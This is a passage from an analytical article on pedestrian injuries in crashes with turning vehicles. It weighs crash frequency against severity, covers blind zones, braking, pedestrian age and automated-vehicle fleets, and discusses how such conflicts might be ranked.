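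These national figures don't clearly support the Utah result. Dividing total cost by number of crashes gives about $419,000 for a left-turn crash and $400,000 for a right-turn crash, compared with $1.9 million when the driver was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing. Left turns cost more in total mainly because there were nearly three times as many left-turn crashes as right-turn crashes. The Utah data cover only intersections with signals, where many drivers turn right from a stop, so right-turn crashes may be unusually mild there. The national costs also rely on converting police officers' rough injury codes into medical ones, which could make a real difference harder to detect.

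The newest federal ranking, from the 2024 crash investigations discussed earlier, puts the exit-crosswalk conflict third, but it counts every injured person equally, regardless of how severe the injury was.

The newest test programme is Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), revised in July. It tests turning vehicles separately for each walking direction, which can reveal a system that detects pedestrians walking one way but misses those walking the other. The tests don't measure which direction leads to more harm. The US braking standard has no turning tests, and this omission is easier to justify with data on deaths than with data on injuries.

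### What should come first?

One argument for ranking frequent failures to yield first is that video shows how common they are. In Changsha, drivers yielded in only about a fifth of conflicts at intersections with conflicting signals. Collisions at low speeds can also be harmful. Campolettano and colleagues estimate a 10% chance that a pedestrian falls when hit at 2.8 mph, and in their sample everyone hit at more than 10 mph fell. They cite a Paris study in which hitting the ground caused injuries in more than half of the impacts below 30 km/h. The argument is weakest in linking conflicts to crashes, because most drivers who cut in front of a pedestrian know the pedestrian is there, and pedestrians often dodge a slow car at the last moment.

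The argument for concentrating on rare, fast turns is based on the injury curve, the Los Angeles speeds and the Utah records. It has the best evidence on severity but little on frequency, since nobody has counted how many left-turning drivers reach an occupied crosswalk at 20 mph. It does support a practical measure, hardened centerlines, which reduce the fastest turns most.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to rank because an obstructed view is a cause of both fast and slow conflicts, not a separate type of conflict. Police recorded an obstructed view in only 9% of the turning crashes that Jermakian and Zuby studied, but in 14% of the deaths. They warn that these records probably miss many cases. A driver may not realise that one of the car's pillars hid the pedestrian.

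The blind-zone results from Hu and Cicchino suggest a much bigger problem. Suppose that 20% of vehicles have a small driver-side blind zone, 55% a medium one and 25% a large one. If their odds ratios of 1.62 and 1.75 reflect cause and effect, giving every vehicle a small blind zone would prevent this share of left-turn crashes with pedestrians:

1 − 1/(0.20 + 0.55 × 1.62 + 0.25 × 1.75) ≈ 35%

Drivers who never see the pedestrian also hit them harder, because they don't brake. A car turning at 27 km/h without braking has a 13% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian of average age. If the driver brakes firmly over the last 2 m, the impact speed falls to about 20 km/h and the risk to 8%. Police reported braking in only 3% of the turning crashes in the 2011 typology, compared with 13% when the vehicle was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing. Braking often goes unrecorded, but the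 difference is consistent with turning drivers noticing the pedestrian too late or not at all. It can't show whether a pillar blocked the driver's view or the driver wasn't paying attention.

Age affects more than one of the three quantities. In the earlier worked example, a slower walker was nearly 30% more likely to be in the dangerous stretch when a driver set off. A 70-year-old hit at 15 mph is also about 2.7 times as likely as a 30-year-old to be seriously injured. Together, if drivers treat both alike, these differences make the older person's risk of serious injury per crossing about 3.5 times as high. The ages of the people killed in New York's left-turn crashes also suggest that older pedestrians face more risk. But drivers may wait longer for someone who is visibly slow, and nobody has measured whether they do so often enough to offset the extra risk.

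Pedestrians' age is therefore more useful for choosing where to act than for choosing which kind of turn to target. Near a care home or hospital, even the slow conflict in the worked ranking deserves attention. Elsewhere, the fastest turns are the more likely source of serious injuries, and the worst are those in which the driver also can't see the pedestrian.

### Does the order change for automated vehicles?

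One reason to rank fast, same-direction conflicts first is that human drivers can be impatient, divide their attention and have their view blocked by pillars. Automated vehicles largely avoid these problems, and developers can limit the vehicles' turning speed. Their remaining errors are more likely to involve mispredicting what a pedestrian will do.

That could make the opposite-direction pedestrian the most important case. In the earlier example, a same-direction pedestrian walks for 5.7 s before reaching the car's path, but an opposite-direction pedestrian walks for only 3.0 s, so the software has about half as long to observe them and correct a wrong prediction. Someone hesitating on the curb is even harder to predict because they might step off at any moment. Human drivers can misjudge the same person too, or may not look at all.

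Errors in prediction may also cause less harm. A system that is already tracking a person can brake as soon as they move unexpectedly, and braking even in the last few metres reduces the risk of injury. But every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a mistake about hesitant pedestrians could recur at every similar crosswalk until the company fixes it.

The available evidence is not enough to rank these interactions. The test-fleet results described earlier don't separate autonomous from manual driving, and Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to rank by type of turn.

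Waiting for more injury data would take a very long time. Campolettano and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Los Angeles are involved in about one serious pedestrian injury every 20 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 14. If New York's 19% share applied, only two or three of those would have come from left turns, and a safer fleet would have had fewer.

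Campolettano and colleagues suggest adding up the estimated injury risk of every collision, so that five collisions with a 10% risk each count as much as one with a 50% risk. Companies could extend this to near-collisions by estimating how fast the car would have hit the pedestrian if neither had reacted. They would also need to record which curb the pedestrian came from and whether the error was in detection, prediction or planning. The estimates would still depend on how often each kind of near-collision becomes a collision.

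Ranking these interactions only by pedestrians' injuries would also leave out injuries to people in the cars. If everyone's injuries count, rear-end crashes after a mid-turn stop could rank higher for automated vehicles than for human drivers.
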